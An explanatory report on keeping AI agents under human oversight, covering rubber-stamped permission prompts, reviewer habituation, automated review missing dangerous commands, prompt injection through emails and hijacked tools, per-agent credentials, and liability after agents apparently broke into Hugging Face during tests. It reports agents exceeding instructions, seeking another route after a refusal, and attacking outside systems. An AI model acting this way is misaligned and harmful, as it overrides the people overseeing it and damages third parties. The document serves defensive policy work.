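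In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some may simply prefer a different approach, but people seem to look more closely at plans than at commands.

Longer experience may also reduce scrutiny. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of line-specific comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation but cannot rule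 out that the agents' code improved.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. They also found that agents went beyond their instructions while staying within their permissions. Agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, as they did in Han's attacks, so a single refusal may not stop them.

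Writing rules in advance reduces the number of prompts, but Michael and Roesner found that such permissions may not fit later situations. They also found that users often have to choose between repeated prompts and an automated review they cannot inspect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites their analysis, which covered 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents.

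Automated review does not fully replace human review. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. In a separate test by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with auto mode on. But the attacks had been tuned against an older model, so the result may not hold against attackers who adapt to auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

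The evidence supports asking people for approval rarely, about actions that are hard to undo, and in words that describe the effect. "Delete 340 files from Contracts" gives a reviewer more to judge than a line of shell code. The joint guidance also says that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Nobody has yet measured how well people do with a few well-written prompts like this.

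### Whose name is in the log

Suppose Maria, an accountant, lets an AI assistant use her login, and the log later shows that Maria changed a supplier's bank details. She may have done it herself, or asked the assistant to do it, or the assistant may have followed an instruction in a stranger's email. The log entry is the same in all three cases.

The NCSC therefore advises giving every agent its own identity, separate from any person's, with only the permissions its task requires. The agent's credentials should expire as soon as practical. The table compares Maria's login with an agent credential that lasts 15 minutes and opens only the invoices folder.

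| After an incident | Maria's login | The agent's own credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change? | Maria or the agent | The agent, working for Maria |
| What else was within reach? | Everything Maria can open | The invoices folder |
| How long does a stolen copy work? | Until somebody notices and cancels it | At most 15 minutes |
| How can an administrator stop the agent? | By locking Maria out as well | By cancelling its credential |
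| Whose words caused the change? | Unknown | Still unknown |

The last row remains a problem because the model is a confusable deputy. The credential shows which agent acted, but not whether it was following Maria's request or the stranger's. The transcripts that the NCSC wants organisations to keep can show which texts the agent had read, so an investigator can at least find the stranger's email.

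A separate identity with broad permissions can even increase the risk. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent. The agent's permissions let the attacker change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. Narrow permissions would have prevented most of this damage.

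Short credential lifetimes protect less against agents than against people, because agents work faster. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged at least 36 actions every 15 minutes, so a 15-minute credential can still allow a lot of harm if it gives access to the wrong things. Deciding what access it should give is again difficult, because it requires writing a policy for a task described in ordinary language.

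The NCSC also suggests that a proxy, a program between the agent and the outside service, add the credential to each request. The agent then never receives the credential, so it cannot reveal it, though a stranger's text can still trick the agent into making a request that the proxy will approve.

Someone still has to act on clear records and alerts. OpenAI's June alert reached its responders, but the test continued. In a May post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC wrote that people remain accountable for deploying an agent, for the access and safeguards they give it, and for the consequences. Before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should name who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The NCSC adds that these people need the power and the incentive to intervene.

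### Who pays for the damage

Official advice does not settle who has to compensate the victims. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Courts often consider whether a harm was foreseeable when deciding whether someone was careless, so the alerts of 27 June and 5 July may help California's case. OpenAI can point out that it meant the tests to stay isolated and that it repaired the compromised service before restarting them. No court has yet ruled on these arguments.

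A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. A victim would have a claim even if no person had intended the attack. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage.

Such a rule would fit the July case well, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the harness and administered the network. It would fit less well when different parties hold these roles. For example, a company might download an open-weight model, connect it to its payment system and set no limits. The company and its administrator could see or stop this, but the model's developer could not.
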